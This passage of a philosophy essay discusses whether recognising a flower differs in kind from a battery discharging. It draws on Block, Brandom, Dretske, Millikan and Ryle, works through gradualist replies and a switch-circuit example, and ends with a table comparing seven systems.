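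Ned Block argued in 1981 that sensible behaviour, however varied, is not enough for intelligence either. He imagined a machine that can hold a sensible conversation of limited length on any subject. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length in advance. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins with what both sides have typed so far and copies the next line from it. Block thought the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

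A small version of his machine could handle the 25 squares, which have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible patterns of dark and light. Someone could write "flower" or "not a flower" on a card for each pattern, and a clerk could find the right card. The answers would match those of the rule about the four neighbours. But the rule uses what the flowers have in common, while the cards list each case separately, so a wrong answer on one card wouldn't affect any other.

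Listing every case quickly becomes impossible. A screen of 30 by 30 squares has about 10²⁷¹ patterns, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A gradualist can therefore say that anything that behaves well in a large enough range of situations must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers. Block's machine still shows that behaviour and intelligence are different, even if behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in practice. People also look up answers, for example when they remember that seven times eight is 56.

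### What the stricter tests cost

Brandom's test clearly excludes the battery, but it also excludes infants. A toddler who points at roses but not at tulips may know almost nothing about what follows from something being a rose. The test also excludes bees and probably most other animals, however well they sort pictures. Brandom can accept this because his test is about concepts, and he doesn't deny that infants and animals perceive and feel. A defender of the objection who used the test to decide what is intelligent would have to say that infants and these animals have no intelligence at all, which is much less plausible.

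Tests that depend on a system's history face a different problem. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact copy of the person in the garden, which philosophers call Swampman. It would bend down to smell a rose exactly as the person does, but it has never learned anything and has no ancestors, so on Dretske's and Millikan's accounts its states don't represent roses. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* sets out the common reaction that any theory with this result must be wrong. Millikan could say that reactions to such a strange case are a poor guide. That seems reasonable, but it is odd if someone's ability to recognise a rose can depend entirely on events that left no trace in them.

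Weaker tests count too many things as intelligent. A vending machine's slot accepts the right coin whichever way round it goes in, rejects most other coins, and sometimes accepts a fake. If being usually right and occasionally wrong is enough for intelligence, the slot has some intelligence. But a defender of the objection can exclude the battery and the shadow without a perfect test, because both fail even the weaker tests for recognising flowers.

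### How gradualists can reply

The tests can be passed to different degrees. A rule can find a flower in one position or in 24, and a bee can choose correctly slightly more often than chance or nearly every time. A child can know two things about roses and later two hundred. So even if recognition is different from discharging a battery, a long series of intermediate cases may connect them.

In an interview with Open Philanthropy (2016), Tomasik agreed with his interviewer that there is probably no sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, just as there is none between face recognition software and other programs. The comparison also applies to intelligence. Wolfram Science goes further and says that even adapting to complex situations and handling abstract representations occur in systems nobody would normally call intelligent.

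A second reply is that nerve cells are like batteries in some ways. Pumps in the cell's membrane move charged atoms until the inside is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside, roughly a twentieth of the voltage of a household battery. When the cell fires, channels open and charge rushes in, briefly reversing the voltage in about a thousandth of a second. When Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their equations for this process in 1952, they drew the membrane as a circuit with batteries in it. A person recognises a rose through a vast number of these discharges, so if a battery merely undergoes physical processes rather than doing anything, the same is true of a brain.

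Ryle's own comparison of recognition to winning a race helps the gradualist. Winning depends on how a runner compares with the others, and it doesn't require any leg movement that the losers can't make. Calling recognition an achievement therefore doesn't show that an extra process occurs in the brain.

Image classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled photographs, can recognise roses at different angles and in different lighting, and they can mistake plastic roses for real ones. They run on chips whose transistors only switch currents on and off. So if the objection is that recognition can't come from ordinary electrical processes, it is false.

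### Parts and organisation

This doesn't mean that the electrical processes have a little intelligence of their own. Suppose an engineer puts a light sensor behind every square on the screen except the four corners, which the flower's shadow never covers. For each of the nine squares not at the edge, the engineer connects five switches in a row between a battery and a bell, one for that square and one for each of its four neighbours. When a square is dark, its sensor closes every switch for that square. The bell rings only if at least one of the nine squares and its four neighbours are all dark.

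This device rings for the flower in all 24 positions and stays silent for the twig. It responds to a shadow, but its battery discharges through the bell just as it did through the bulb. The ability to recognise a flower comes from how the engineer connected the 45 switches, none of which has that ability itself.

The device also shows that a gradualist can be right about intermediate cases but wrong about the battery. With only the chain around the middle square, the device would detect the flower in four of its 24 positions, and adding the other chains one by one would raise the number to 24. So the device can be better or worse at recognising flowers. But if the engineer removes all the chains and connects the battery directly to the bell, the bell rings whatever is on the screen, so the battery by itself does not recognise flowers even slightly.

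A strong gradualist could point out that a bare battery does sort things, because it drives a current through a spoon, whichever way round the spoon is, but not through a dry twig. Brandom's iron does the same kind of sorting. But the battery can't be wrong about whether the spoon conducts, since its only response is the current itself.

Dretske, quoted in the Texas A&M notes, compares explaining thought to writing a recipe for a cake. The recipe can't list a small cake as an ingredient, because following it wouldn't teach anyone what a cake is. An explanation of thought likewise has to start with parts that can't think, as in Dennett's team of ever simpler agents.

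### Three meanings of "kind"

Whether recognising a flower is a different kind of process depends on what "kind" means. If it means a kind of material, the objection is weak, because brains and batteries both work by moving charged particles. Godfrey-Smith (2023) describes the familiar view that a system can have a mind because of its organisation, whatever it is made from. Some philosophers think instead that living tissue matters, but they need an argument for that, and the example of the rose doesn't provide one.

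If "kind" means a kind of organisation, the objection is much stronger. A recogniser has parts that respond to a pattern as a whole, treat many different versions of it alike and use the result to control something else. The battery and the shadow have no such parts. Some cases, such as the coin slot, are borderline, but others are still clear. In a discussion of *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Piccinini similarly thought that even if simple robots have some cognitive abilities without representing anything, nothing very interesting follows about the central cases of cognition.

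"Kind" can also mean the kind of explanation a process needs. A chemist can explain why a battery went flat by describing its reactions. Physics can also describe every movement of a person who bends down to smell a plastic rose, but light reflecting from plastic obeys the laws of physics, so this description doesn't show that the person made a mistake. To explain the mistake, we have to mention that the person thought the rose was real.

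Scaruffi explains in *The Nature of Consciousness* that Dretske distinguished the cause that makes something happen now from the cause that made the system work that way. A thermostat turns on the heater now because the room has cooled, and it works that way because someone designed it to. A person bends down now because light from the petals has reached their eyes, and they respond that way because similar sights in the past came with real roses, which smelled good. In Dretske's view, what a state indicated in the past can therefore help explain what the person does now. An engineer also connected the battery to the bulb, but the battery's state has no comparable behaviour to guide.

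The objection is easiest to defend with this meaning, which is still compatible with gradualism. A bee that learns which flowers have nectar needs a similar explanation, though probably a simpler one. But this meaning doesn't give strong gradualists a reason to include the battery or the shadow.

The table below applies the tests to seven systems. The image classifier is a program that only labels pictures, and the person is an adult. "Disputed" means the answer depends on which philosopher's account one accepts or the evidence is unclear. For example, the classifier's training might give it functions of its own, or its functions might all come from the people who use it. The bacterium's status is disputed for several reasons, including mixed evidence on whether single cells can learn.

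| System | Identifies something despite irrelevant changes | Can be mistaken | Learns from results | Does more than look up answers | Knows what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shadow | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Disputed | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Honeybee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
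| Image classifier | Yes | Disputed | Yes, in training | Yes | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
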